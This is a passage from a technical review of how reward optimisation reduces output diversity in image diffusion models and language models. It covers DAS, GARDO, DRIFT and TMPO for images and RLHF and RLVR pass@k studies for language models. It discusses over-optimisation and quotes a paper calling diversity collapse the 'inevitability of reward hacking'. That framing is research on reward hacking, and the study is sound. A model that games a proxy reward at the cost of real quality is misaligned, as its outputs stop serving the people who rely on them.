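Sampling directly from a target distribution avoids over-optimisation only if that distribution is itself good. Kim and colleagues write that DAS can avoid over-optimisation "by directly sampling from the target distribution", but in the four-mode example, exact sampling at λ = 10 almost always produces the overrated mode D, and with enough particles DAS would do the same.

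A test with two rewards shows a similar problem in real images. Kim and colleagues gave the aesthetic score a weight of w and a rescaled CLIPScore, which measures how well the image matches the prompt, a weight of 1 − w. Across these weights, DAS achieved better combinations of the two scores than DDPO and AlignProp. But when the prompt asked for classic cars on a city street with people and a dog, DAS drew the dog consistently only when w was below 0.9. The aesthetic score doesn't depend on the prompt, so optimising it does little to keep the dog in the image.

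The choice of β therefore still matters. Kim and colleagues recommend trying values from 0.1 down to 0.0001 with four particles, then refining the search around the best one. They don't say how to judge which is best. Selecting β by the target reward alone would tend to favour a low value. Using unseen rewards would be better, but they would then stop being an independent check.

For PickScore, DAS used β = 0.0001, or λ = 10,000. At that strength, a difference of 0.001 in score changes the odds between two images by a factor of 22,000. Suppose the scores for one prompt were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.005. Exact tilting would then raise the mean by λσ², or 0.25, which is more than the base model's average score. Images can't score that high, so the exact target would contain only images close to the best the base model can produce. By comparison, DAS raised the score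 by 0.036.

DAS therefore probably stops far short of its target on PickScore, which may be one reason it keeps so much diversity. It also seems to undershoot at λ = 1. In the CIFAR-10 comparison by Shekhar and colleagues, its typical classifier probability was 58%, compared with 74% for the tree search that converges to the exact target. In practice, β in DAS works partly as a step size. The suggested recipe sets β so that the gradient's push is between a fifth and five times that of an older guidance method. More particles could bring the samples closer to the target and so make them less varied, but the 128-particle test didn't measure diversity.

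### Learning the reward from 1,024 scores

In some applications, each score takes too much compute or human effort for the sampler to call the reward at every step. Kim and colleagues simulated this by allowing only 1,024 evaluations of the aesthetic score. In each round, they generated images, scored them and trained a small surrogate network on the results. DAS then sampled from the base model tilted by the surrogate, using four particles and β = 0.005. The competing method, SEIKO, fine-tuned the generator on the surrogate by direct backpropagation. Both methods gave a bonus to images whose scores the surrogate was uncertain about. The UCB versions estimated this uncertainty with a linear model, and the Bootstrap versions used several surrogates.

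| Measure | DAS-UCB | SEIKO-UCB | DAS-Bootstrap | SEIKO-Bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic score (target) | 6.77 | 6.88 | 6.73 | 6.51 |
| ImageReward | 1.25 | −0.31 | 1.27 | −1.01 |
| HPSv2 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| LPIPS | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| TCE | 41.1 | 38.5 | 40.6 | 40.4 |

SEIKO-UCB's aesthetic score is only 0.11 higher than DAS-UCB's, but its ImageReward score is 1.56 lower and its animals looked distorted. This is the paper's clearest evidence that two methods can reach similar proxy rewards while differing greatly in other ways. The diversity results are less uniform, since TCE hardly differs between the two Bootstrap versions.

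The surrogate also lets DAS use rewards that have no gradient. With 4,096 evaluations of file size, DAS reduced the average from 116 to 71 kilobytes, while DDPO reached 84. Diversity rose from 39.8 to 43.4 as measured by TCE but fell from 0.66 to 0.62 as measured by LPIPS.

### Better starting points and better moves

DAS starts from ordinary random noise. Oh, Kim and Lee (2026) argue in *Parallel Tempering Initial Sampling in Inference-Time Reward Alignment* that this fails when very little of the noise leads to a high reward. If one starting point in a million is promising and the reward gap is large enough, the best distribution over starting points is on the order of 14 nats (log 1,000,000) from ordinary noise. Tempering makes the transition smoother, but a few particles and a limited number of steps may still not be enough.

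An earlier method, Ψ-Sampler, searches for good starting noise. It repeatedly mixes the current noise with fresh noise, moves it slightly along the reward's gradient, and accepts or rejects the result by a rule that preserves the tilted distribution over starting noise. Because the moves are small, the search can get stuck. For example, if the prompt specifies positions for four objects, the search may settle on noise that gets two right and never reach noise that gets all four right, because the noise in between produces worse arrangements.

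Oh and colleagues therefore run four searches in parallel at temperatures of β, 2β, 4β and 8β. The hotter searches move more freely because the reward counts for less. Every few steps, neighbouring searches may swap their current noise. If the hotter one has the higher predicted reward, they always swap. Otherwise, they swap with probability

exp( −(1/T_cold − 1/T_hot) · (r_cold − r_hot)/β ),

where T is the multiple of β. If r/β is 14 in the coldest search and 10 in the next, the probability is exp(−½ × 4), or 14%. These occasional swaps in the wrong direction are necessary to keep each search's distribution correct. The coldest search then supplies the starting noise for an ordinary particle sampler. CREPE uses the same kind of exchange throughout generation.

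The tests used FLUX.1-schnell, an image generator that needs only a few steps, with 1,000 reward evaluations per method. TDS, unlike DAS, doesn't use tempering. "Best of 4" runs four separate searches without swaps and keeps the one with the highest reward. In the counting task, the methods optimised the error score and did not use the layout measures.

| Task and measure | TDS | DAS | Ψ-Sampler | Best of 4 | Parallel tempering |
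|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex layouts, overlap with requested boxes | 0.287 | 0.265 | 0.266 | 0.273 | 0.274 |
| Complex layouts, ImageReward | 1.034 | 0.861 | 0.625 | 0.781 | 1.411 |
| Simple layouts, overlap with requested boxes | 0.390 | 0.321 | 0.365 | 0.411 | 0.428 |
| Simple layouts, ImageReward | 0.689 | 0.879 | 0.764 | 0.856 | 0.820 |
| Complex counting prompts, error (lower is better) | 3.250 | 3.108 | 4.181 | 2.463 | 1.725 |
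| Simple counting prompts, error (lower is better) | 1.305 | 0.904 | 0.644 | 0.763 | 0.963 |

Parallel tempering clearly helped with the complex counting prompts, and Ψ-Sampler did best on the simple ones. For complex layouts, parallel tempering had by far the highest ImageReward score, but TDS placed the objects slightly better. Each result covers only 20 or 30 prompts, so small differences are unreliable. The starting noise probably also matters more in a generator with few steps than in the 100-step runs of DAS, where particles have more time to change course. Oh et al. measured how well images met the requirements, not how varied they were. The starting points may resemble one another because they all come from one search.

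Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, improve the moves instead of the starting point. DAS uses the gradient at each step to estimate a good direction, whereas their method learns a function that predicts how promising an unfinished output is. A perfect function would make all the weights equal. They learn it in rounds, each time reweighting the samples by part of the remaining tilt and limiting the KL divergence of the round, so this is also tempering, but over rounds of learning. They prove that the path reduces the variance of the remaining weights, and report better alignment for text and images at equal sampling budgets.

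### Matching the temperature to the scores

DAS usually fixes its schedule in advance, but the scores can behave very differently at different stages. In *VGAS*, Kwanyoung Kim (2026) tracked how much the predicted reward changed at each step while several samplers generated DNA, proteins and small molecules. The spread of these changes across particles shrank by a factor of 3.7 to 27.7 during generation. At a fixed temperature, either a few particles get nearly all the weight at the start, or selection almost stops near the end, when the predictions are most reliable.

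VGAS divides each particle's change in score by the current standard deviation of those changes. At its default setting, a particle whose score improves by one standard deviation more than another's always gets e², or 7.4, times the weight. With the same guided proposals, this raised the median predicted activity of the DNA sequences from 6.84 to 7.33, while a fine-tuned model's median was 5.61. On a test of DNA accessibility that was not used for steering, 99.1% of the VGAS sequences passed, compared with 92.4% of the fine-tuned model's.

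Unlike tempering in DAS, this rule changes the target. Suppose the spread is 0.4 early on and 0.1 later, so the temperatures are 0.2 and 0.05. A particle that gains 0.8 in reward early and 0.2 late has a total log weight of 0.8/0.2 + 0.2/0.05 = 8. Another that gains 0.6 early and 0.4 late has a total of 11. Both finish with the same reward, but the second has about 20 times the weight. DAS avoids this because it multiplies the whole score by s and subtracts the previous value, so the earlier scores cancel and only the final score remains in the product. VGAS also leaves out the correction p/m, so its gradient adds to the tilt.

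The stronger selection made the sequences less varied, as shown by the distance to the nearest neighbour and the share of unique sequences. The benchmark's usual measure, the average distance between pairs, didn't show this. Mean pairwise LPIPS has the same weakness. If 16 equally different images became eight pairs of exact duplicates, their mean pairwise distance would fall by only 7%, while the nearest-neighbour distance would fall to zero. With PickScore as the target, DAS lowered the mean LPIPS distance between Stable Diffusion 1.5's images by 2%, but several of the images could still be near-copies.

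## Image models fine-tuned on a reward until their outputs look alike

DAS and similar samplers leave the model's weights unchanged, so every image takes extra computation. Fine-tuning changes the weights once, and ordinary sampling then produces high-scoring images. In the tests by Kim and colleagues, fine-tuned models reached high scores but lost much of their variety. That loss may be unavoidable at high reward, or a better training method might reach the same reward and keep more variety.

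### Two ways to train on a reward

DDPO (denoising diffusion policy optimisation) applies reinforcement learning to the denoising steps, as Gupta, Ahuja and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Simple and Effective Reinforcement Learning Method for Text-to-Image Diffusion Fine-tuning*. Because each denoising step is a draw from a normal distribution, we can compute the probability density of every draw. Once the finished picture has a score, DDPO changes the weights in the direction

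( r(x_0) − b ) · Σ ∇ log p(x_{t−1} | x_t),

where x_0 is the finished picture, the sum runs over the denoising steps, and b is a running average of the rewards for the same prompt. If a picture scores above b, every draw that led to it becomes more likely. If it scores below b, they all become less likely. DDPO follows PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard algorithm that reuses each batch for several updates and removes the incentive to change a draw's probability by more than a small fraction per round.

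DDPO needs only a score for each picture, so it works with rewards that have no gradient, such as file size. But one score per picture gives little information about what to change, so training needs many pictures.

If the reward is a neural network, it can also provide a gradient, which shows how the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. DRaFT passes this gradient back through the denoising steps to the model's weights. Going back through every step takes a lot of memory, so a common version, DRaFT-1, uses only the last one. AlignProp uses randomly chosen steps. DRaFT trains a LoRA, a small set of extra weights added to the frozen base model. These weights act at every denoising step, which is probably why training on the last step alone can still change a picture's composition.

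### The optimum without a penalty

*Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues, 2024) proves that without a penalty, the optimum for even a perfect reward is a point mass, meaning that the image generator always produces the same image for a given prompt. Korbak and colleagues had pointed out the same problem for language models.

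The result assumes that the model can represent any distribution and that a single image has the highest reward. If several images tie for the highest reward, every mixture of them is optimal, including one that gives them equal probability. Assuming a single best image is reasonable for a learned score, where exact ties are rare. The assumption fails for a rule that only checks whether a picture contains two red apples, because many different pictures pass.

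Jena and colleagues call their result the inevitability of reward hacking, but it concerns only diversity and doesn't imply that the highest-scoring image is bad. The developers of DRaFT had blamed deficiencies in the reward and tried switching off random parts of the reward network during training. Jena and colleagues show that this can't restore diversity, because averaging over the random parts gives another fixed reward with its own highest-scoring image.

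Training usually stops long before it reaches the optimum. *DiverseGRPO* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides a model's images into modes and finds that reward maximisation changes each mode's share at a rate equal to the share times the amount by which the mode's average reward exceeds the overall mean. Exact tilting obeys the same equation as λ rises. As long as the modes' average rewards stay fixed, training time t therefore acts as the tilt strength, and stopping early acts like a weaker tilt. If two equally common modes have average rewards that differ by 0.1, their shares reach 90% and 10% at t = 22, and 99% and 1% at t = 46. Real training can collapse faster, since it may also amplify likely outcomes and chance differences.

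### KL penalties and LoRA scaling

Jena and colleagues tested two ways of keeping a fine-tuned model close to the original. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the larger SDXL with DRaFT-1, using PickScore or HPSv2 as the reward. One method penalised the squared difference between the fine-tuned and original models' noise predictions, summed over the denoising steps. They used this penalty because the KL divergence between the two models' distributions of finished images has no simple formula, but the sum of the divergences at each step is an upper bound on it.

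They tried eight penalty strengths between β = 0.1 and β = 50. SDXL produced high-quality images at β = 10, but Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at that value and did best at 0.1, so a value that works for one model can fail for another. Each run took 32 GPU-hours, so one sweep of all eight values took 256 GPU-hours.

LoRA scaling multiplies the extra weights by a factor a between 0 (the base model) and 1 (the tuned model), with no further training. Jena and colleagues show that this is equivalent to training with a penalty on the distance from the base weights, where a penalty of strength s gives a = 1/(1 + s). Their proof approximates the loss by a quadratic around the tuned model. This approximation would have to hold as far back as the base weights, which is doubtful for a model that has changed enough to collapse.

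### Using the base model for the early steps

Both remedies constrain all denoising steps equally, although the early steps matter most for diversity. When DiverseGRPO made images share more and more of their denoising steps, sharing the first third accounted for about 66% of the loss of diversity. The early steps largely determine the composition, and the later ones add detail.

Annealed Importance Guidance (AIG), which Jena and colleagues propose, therefore starts with the base model and gradually hands over to the tuned one. At each step it combines their predictions:

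γ(t) · base prediction + ( 1 − γ(t) ) · tuned prediction, with γ(t) = 1 − ( (T − t)/T )^p.

Here t falls from T (pure noise) to 0. With p = 2, the base model has 75% of the weight halfway through sampling and 44% after three quarters of the steps. A higher p keeps the base model's weight high for longer. The user can change p without retraining, but most steps need a prediction from both models.

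AIG takes its name from annealed importance sampling, a statistical method that moves samples through a series of intermediate distributions and corrects them with weights. The last distribution in AIG's series is the tuned model's own, so an exact sampler would reproduce the collapse. AIG keeps its variety because it doesn't sample that distribution exactly. It leaves out the weights, and its late steps can't move a picture from one composition to another.

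Jena and colleagues compared the methods by plotting reward against diversity for many settings of each. With PickScore as the reward, AIG gave the best trade-off for both generators, generally followed by LoRA scaling and then the KL penalty. With HPSv2, AIG's lead was smaller, and the KL penalty came second, ahead of LoRA scaling.

The diversity measures all compared a model's images with the base model's, from 50 images for each of 40 prompts. The base model has a perfect score by definition, so a method can do well by staying close to it. To reduce this effect, Jena and colleagues added a spectral distance, which compares only how widely the two sets of images spread in each main direction:

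Σ ( s_i − s'_i )²,

where s_i and s'_i are the eigenvalues of the two sets' covariance matrices. A change of style that shifts all images equally doesn't affect it. Like truncated CLIP entropy, though, it can't distinguish several tight clusters from one broad cloud.

In a user study, 36 participants cast more than 1,500 votes comparing sets of nine images from AIG with sets of nine from plain DRaFT. They preferred AIG for both diversity and quality, and it followed the prompts no worse. The result held when each participant counted equally. But the study didn't compare AIG with the KL penalty or LoRA scaling, so it shows only that AIG improves on DRaFT with no restraint.

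AIG also works only if there is a high-scoring image near each composition that the base model produces. Jena and colleagues expect this to be true when raising the score requires a change of style, but not when it requires changing the number or position of objects, which the early steps have already fixed.

### Selective penalties and diversity bonuses

Several newer methods try to prevent the collapse during training. They build on GRPO, which usually divides each image's advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

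The usual KL penalty divides the squared difference between the fine-tuned and reference models' steps by the variance of the noise. This variance is largest in the early steps, so the penalty is weakest when diversity is most at risk. DiverseGRPO (Liu et al.) drops the division and applies the penalty only to the first four steps.

They also add a bonus for unusual images. They sort a prompt's N images into clusters by visual similarity, and each image in a cluster of size n gets a bonus of 0.7√(N/n). If 16 images form clusters of 12 and 4, each image in the larger cluster gets about 0.81 and each image in the smaller one gets 1.4. An image alone in its cluster would get 2.8, even if it is unusual only because it is broken, so the quality score has to offset the bonus.

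DiverseGRPO raised diversity by 14% to 19% over Flow-GRPO, a version of GRPO for image generators, at almost the same quality in three combinations of generator and reward. Diversity was measured with DreamSim, a network trained to match human judgements of visual similarity, which DiverseGRPO also used to form its clusters. Flow-GRPO ran without its KL penalty because the penalty slowed the gain in quality, so some of the improvement may come from having any penalty at all. However, the bonus raised diversity further when Liu and colleagues added it to their penalty.

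*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) applies a KL penalty only to the roughly 10% of images whose reward looks least reliable. It compares the share of the batch that each image beats on the proxy reward with the average share it beats on two other reward models. An image that beats 95% of the batch on the proxy but an average of 45% on the others is suspicious.

GARDO also replaces the reference model from time to time with the current one, so that the penalty doesn't hold back further progress. This weakens the restraint, because the strengths of successive tilts add up. Tilting p·exp(λr) by λ again gives p·exp(2λr). If the penalty covered every image and training reached its target before each reset, ten rounds at β = 0.04 would be equivalent to one at β = 0.004.

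For diversity, GARDO multiplies each positive advantage by the image's distance to its nearest neighbour in the group. A good image with a near-copy then earns almost nothing. Negative advantages stay as they are, so a bad image can't gain from being unusual. He and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval, with HPSv3 as an unseen measure of quality:

| Model | GenEval (reward) | HPSv3 (unseen) | Diversity |
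|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
| GRPO, KL penalty, no division by standard deviation | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| GARDO without the distance factor | 0.95 | 8.61 | 20.0 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

GARDO reached the same reward as unpenalised GRPO, and its outputs were more diverse than the base model's. This is consistent with the point-mass theorem, since many different pictures can pass GenEval's checks. GARDO's HPSv3 score was still below the base model's, so it reduced over-optimisation without eliminating it.

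PickScore gives a finer ranking, and there the loss of diversity is harder to avoid. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared several methods on it in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, which introduces DRIFT. DRIFT has three parts:

- It generates twice as many images as it needs and trains on a closely related half, leaving out outliers whose rewards could pull the model too hard in one direction.
- It adds noise to the numerical representation of the prompt during training, mostly in the early steps.
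- It rewards each image for differing from the rest of its group, up to a limit.

These are the results for Stable Diffusion 1.5, with PickScore rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

| Model | Reward | DreamSim diversity | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.27 | 0.75 | 79.0 |
| DDPO | 0.59 | 0.40 | 39.2 |
| GRPO | 0.59 | 0.38 | 36.9 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 0.55 | 0.42 | 43.7 |
| GARDO | 0.62 | 0.46 | 42.1 |
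| DiverseGRPO | 0.65 | 0.45 | 41.4 |
| DRIFT | 0.92 | 0.57 | 44.9 |

DRIFT is ahead of every other tuned model in all three columns. Its lead is much smaller on the Vendi score than on DreamSim, which it used during training. It keeps 76% of the base model's diversity on DreamSim and 57% on the Vendi score.

DRIFT includes a theorem that its diversity reward leaves the optimal model unchanged. This can't be right for the reward it derives, which is the original score plus a bonus for the finished image's distance from the others. Suppose two images score 1.0 and 0.95, and each image in a pair gets an extra 0.2 if the two differ. Always producing the first gives an average reward of 1.0. Producing each half the time gives 0.975 plus an average bonus of 0.1, or 1.075, so the bonus protects diversity by changing the optimum.

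### Training towards a distribution

*TMPO* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trains the model to match a target distribution instead of maximising reward. For each prompt, it generates 27 images from a tree with three branching points and three branches at each. Each path through the tree has a target share q_i proportional to exp(λ·r_i), where r_i is the path's reward. The advantage is log(q_i/p_i), where p_i is the share the model gives that path.

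If a model gives two equally good images probabilities of 80% and 20%, the target is 50% each. The advantages are then log(0.5/0.8) = −0.47 and log(0.5/0.2) = +0.92, so training makes the probabilities more equal. GRPO would give both images an advantage of zero.

Li and colleagues attribute the benefit to the forward KL divergence, because averaging log(q_i/p_i) with weights q_i gives that divergence. However, training averages over the model's own samples, and the average of ∇log p · log(p/q) under p is the gradient of the reverse KL(p‖q). Apart from clipping and the normalisation within each group, TMPO therefore performs gradient descent on the reverse KL. A kind of image that appears in none of the 27 paths still provides no training signal. The benefit more likely comes from the new target, which favours an even spread over equally good paths. This agrees with GX-Chen and colleagues,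 who argue that the target matters more than the direction of the divergence.

The target also leaves out the base model, so a model trained to match it over all possible images could give poor images too much probability, as can happen with a target proportional to the reward. Comparing only paths that the model itself has sampled limits this risk.

Li and colleagues report that TMPO gives 9.1% more diversity on average than earlier methods. When they trained the generator FLUX.1-dev on PickScore, TMPO raised the score from 22.60 to 24.28 and the mean distance between images from 0.214 to 0.252. Flow-GRPO, this time with a KL penalty, reached a score of 24.21 and a distance of 0.209. Its diversity hardly fell, whereas GRPO lost about half in the DRIFT tests. The size of the collapse evidently depends on the generator, the penalty, the length of training and the measure of diversity.

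*Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (DAV) trains on images found by search. In each round, the search uses the current model to propose several candidates per denoising step and picks among them by estimated value, using the reward's gradient where there is one. Training then makes the resulting denoising paths more likely, which minimises the forward KL from the search results to the model. The next round searches with the improved model, so the tilt accumulates as it does with GARDO's resets. When the search used only the original model, the aesthetic score did not rise.

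They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 40 animal prompts. DAV-KL adds a penalty for moving away from the original model:

| Model | Aesthetic score (reward) | LPIPS diversity | ImageReward (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.40 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| DDPO | 6.83 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| DRaFT | 7.22 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| DAV | 8.04 | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| DAV-KL | 6.99 | 0.58 | 1.13 |

DAV has a higher reward and more diversity than DDPO and DRaFT, even though the researchers used the last checkpoint before visible over-optimisation for those two. The diversity figure averages over images from all prompts, so it partly reflects differences between subjects, such as a cat and a horse. It would stay well above zero even if all the cat images looked alike.

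### An unavoidable trade-off or an inefficient optimiser

LOOP, the method that Gupta and colleagues propose, improves the optimiser without changing what it optimises. Like RLOO, it generates several outputs per prompt and compares each with the average of the others. If four images score 5, 6, 7 and 8, the last has an advantage of 8 − 6 = 2. Averaging over four independent images cuts the variance of the update to about a quarter. (The paper's proof divides by 16, which is a slip.)

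With four images per prompt, LOOP had an average aesthetic score of 7.71 on test prompts, compared with 6.68 for DDPO. On a test of whether objects have the requested colours, LOOP scored 0.79 and DDPO 0.68. With two images per prompt, LOOP did no better than DDPO. The four-image version used the same number of prompts as DDPO but generated four times as many images, so part of the gain comes from extra computation.

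DDPO had therefore not reached the highest available reward. Less noise in the updates could also preserve diversity, because chance differences between equally good images would be less likely to grow. Gupta and colleagues present qualitative results on this question, but the reward scores can't show whether diversity is preserved, since a better optimiser may also reach the point mass sooner.

The Pareto frontier lets us distinguish avoidable losses from a real trade-off. It is the set of results where raising the reward means lowering diversity, and raising diversity means lowering the reward. In the four-mode example, exact tilting at λ = 5 has a mean proxy reward of 1.88 and 1.9 effective modes. A model that produces D 88% of the time and A 12% of the time has the same mean reward but only 1.4 effective modes. It is below the frontier, so a better method could recover the lost diversity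 without lowering the reward. Getting back to four effective modes would require all four modes to be equally common, which would lower the mean reward to 1.43.

A published curve of reward against diversity connects only the best results obtained so far. It can show that a method is inefficient if another method gets more diversity at the same reward, with the same base model, prompts and computing budget. Neither method should have trained on the plotted reward or diversity measure, or an over-optimised model may look efficient. Comparing single checkpoints is enough only if one model is ahead on both axes. The DRIFT paper's abstract reports diversity gains of 4% to 81% "at matched alignment", but these are averages over final models whose rewards differ. DRIFT is ahead of DDPO and GRPO on both axes, so those two probably lost more diversity than necessary, though DRIFT also generated extra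 images. DRaFT probably lost more than necessary too, since DAS reached the same aesthetic score of 7.22 in the DAV tests and kept the base model's LPIPS diversity of 0.65.

To show that a loss of diversity is unavoidable, researchers need to know the most diversity any method could keep at a given reward. If diversity means staying close to the base model in KL divergence, exact tilting gives this limit. No such limit is known for DreamSim, LPIPS or the Vendi score on real image generators, so the diversity gap between DRIFT and its base model may be unavoidable at a high PickScore, or a later method may close it. With a small model whose outputs can all be listed, researchers could compute the best possible trade-off between reward and diversity and measure how far each training method falls short of it.

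## Language models trained on rewards: accuracy gained and answers lost

Language models often work on problems whose answers a program can check, so researchers can count the problems a model still solves after training. They can't do the same for image models, because nobody can list every good picture for a prompt. The earliest careful comparison of language models used ordinary text and a learned reward rather than checkable problems.

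### Summaries of Reddit posts

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of teaching the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA language model to summarise Reddit posts. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward comes from a model of people's preferences.

Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to imitate the summaries of about 120,000 posts. Best-of-16 sampled 16 summaries from this fine-tuned model and kept the one scored highest by a reward model, which was trained on about 64,000 human comparisons. Reinforcement learning trained the fine-tuned model further against this reward model, with a KL penalty of β = 0.05. Since both methods optimise the same reward, any difference between them must come from how they optimise it.

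Kirk and colleagues drew 16 summaries of each of 500 posts to measure diversity per prompt, and took one summary of each post to measure diversity across prompts. They scored both sets for variety of wording (distinct n-grams, corrected for length), difference in meaning, and how often sentences contradicted or implied one another.

Reinforcement learning produced summaries of the same post that varied much less in wording and meaning than those from supervised fine-tuning. Variety across posts fell too, though much less, so the model also drifted towards one style whatever the post was about. The logical score didn't distinguish the methods. Best-of-16 was at least as varied across posts as supervised fine-tuning, so the reward model alone can't explain the loss. The distance each method moves from its starting distribution might explain it. Best-of-16 can move at most 1.8 nats from the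 distribution it samples, and reinforcement learning usually goes much further. However, the main comparison for a single post leaves out best-of-16.

GPT-4, standing in for human judges, preferred the best-of-16 summaries to those from reinforcement learning, and both to those from supervised fine-tuning. The order was the same for news articles, which none of the models had trained on. On a second task, instruction following, reinforcement learning ranked first. Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful differences in diversity on that task, possibly because their measures suit short texts.

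They also tried a stronger KL penalty. Quality fell, as expected, but so did the diversity per post. A stronger penalty (a higher β) puts the exact target closer to the fine-tuned model, so this result suggests that training did not reach that target.

A later paper, *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, finds that supervised and reward-based fine-tuning have different effects on uncertainty about the next token and on the variety of whole outputs. The Kempner Institute's *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models* concerns whether a model can imitate a population of people who think differently from one another. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, argue that diversity has little practical value without quality, and count it only among outputs that pass a quality threshold.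 When answers can be checked, correctness can serve as that threshold.

### How accuracy can rise while coverage falls

In mathematics and programming, developers often use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards: a program gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The usual measure of how many problems a model can solve at all is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. For a problem that the model solves with probability p, it is 1 − (1 − p)^k. To estimate it, researchers draw n answers, where n is at least k, count the c correct ones and compute

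pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n. They then average over problems.

Suppose a test has two problems, A and B. The base model solves A 20% of the time and B 2% of the time. After training, the model solves A 80% of the time but B only 0.01% of the time.

| k | Base model, average pass@k | Trained model, average pass@k |
|---|---|---|
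| 1 | 11.0% | 40.0% |
| 4 | 33.4% | 49.9% |
| 16 | 62.4% | 50.1% |
| 64 | 86.3% | 50.3% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 51.3% |

The trained model is far better for someone who wants one answer, but someone who can check hundreds of attempts will no longer find correct answers to half the test problems.

Exact tilting could not produce this result. With rewards of 0 and 1, it multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(λ) on every problem, so no success rate can fall. A tilt that raises the success rate on A from 20% to 80% multiplies the odds by 16, which would raise B from 2% to 25%. If pass@k falls on the training problems, training has failed to reach its target, the exactly tilted distribution.

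One reason may be that hard problems provide little training signal. Only 15% of the base model's groups of eight attempts at B include a correct answer. The other groups contain only wrong answers, so they give GRPO no training signal. Meanwhile, training on A keeps changing weights that the model uses for both problems.

### Coverage during training

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured pass@k with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. They tested models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, programming and questions about pictures. Trained models generally did better at small k, but base models overtook them at large k. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at k = 128.

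They also followed one GRPO run without a KL penalty, starting from Qwen2.5-7B. Each cell gives pass@1 and pass@256 in per cent:

| Training steps | Training problems | Similar test problems | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 / 67.2 | 10.2 / 69.1 | 34.5 / 96.2 |
| 150 | 26.1 / 66.3 | 25.1 / 68.3 | 74.4 / 97.2 |
| 300 | 33.6 / 65.3 | 27.1 / 66.6 | 75.4 / 96.0 |
| 450 | 42.5 / 64.3 | 28.3 / 63.9 | 76.3 / 95.4 |

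Most of the improvement on test problems came in the first 150 steps, with almost no loss of coverage. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by 3.2 points but lowered pass@256 by 4.4 points. Over the whole run, coverage fell by about 43 of the 821 test problems.

Yue and colleagues' figures include exceptions to their claim that base models consistently win at large k. When they compared six training algorithms, all six trained models had a slightly higher pass@256 than the base model on MATH500, and three matched or slightly beat it on the similar test problems. Loss of coverage therefore seems to depend on how long and how hard one trains.

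On the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, the base model solved 23, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On a sample of programming problems, the trained model lost four that the base model could solve and gained one. Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained model's reasoning was already present in the base model. They also checked that the base model assigns high probability to the trained model's solutions, but only on two problems. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's solutions, did raise pass@k at every k.

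### Replies to the coverage result

A correct final answer can be a lucky guess, which becomes more likely with more attempts. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an attempt only if its reasoning is also correct, and finds that training then helps at every k. Guessing probably explains part of the base models' advantage in mathematics, but it can't explain the same pattern in programming, where a solution must pass a set of tests. Yue and colleagues also read the solutions to the hardest school problems that the models had solved. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25.

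*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) reproduces the result with models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, on both training and test problems. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes a two-stage account that allows for both shrinkage and expansion. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) links the loss of diversity to continued training on problems the model already solves.

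Part of the dispute is about what "solvable" means. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts has a 97% chance of failing all 256 attempts in a test. If training raises its success rate to 1%, it has a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once in the same test. This looks like a new ability, but it could equally be called a very rare ability made common. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, concludes that the outcome depends on how close the base model is to solving the task. Training sharpens existing behaviour on tasks where the base model often succeeds, and may bring out new behaviour on tasks near the edge of its competence.

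### Losing ways of solving a problem

A model that still solves a problem may have lost some of its ways of solving it. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, define a strategy by how training affects solutions. Two solutions share a strategy if a training step that makes one more likely also makes the other more likely, and if steps on other solutions affect both similarly. To check that this definition matches the ordinary meaning of "strategy", they had another language model sort correct solutions by method. Solutions with the same method influenced each other much more than solutions with different methods.

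In long runs with GRPO and four related recipes, two of which penalised divergence from the original model, accuracy typically rose and later dropped abruptly. Huang, Xu and Li explain the drop with two theorems. Under their assumptions, training concentrates nearly all the probability for each problem on one strategy. High accuracy over many different problems needs a minimum number of usable strategies, so the two eventually conflict. The theory doesn't cover multiple-choice tests, where every question has the same few possible answers.

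They also derive a warning signal that measures how much the attempts in a group push the model's outputs in the same direction. It equals 1 when the pushes are unrelated and rises towards the number of attempts as the pushes become identical. In their runs, the signal crossed its alarm threshold of 1.013 well before accuracy fell.

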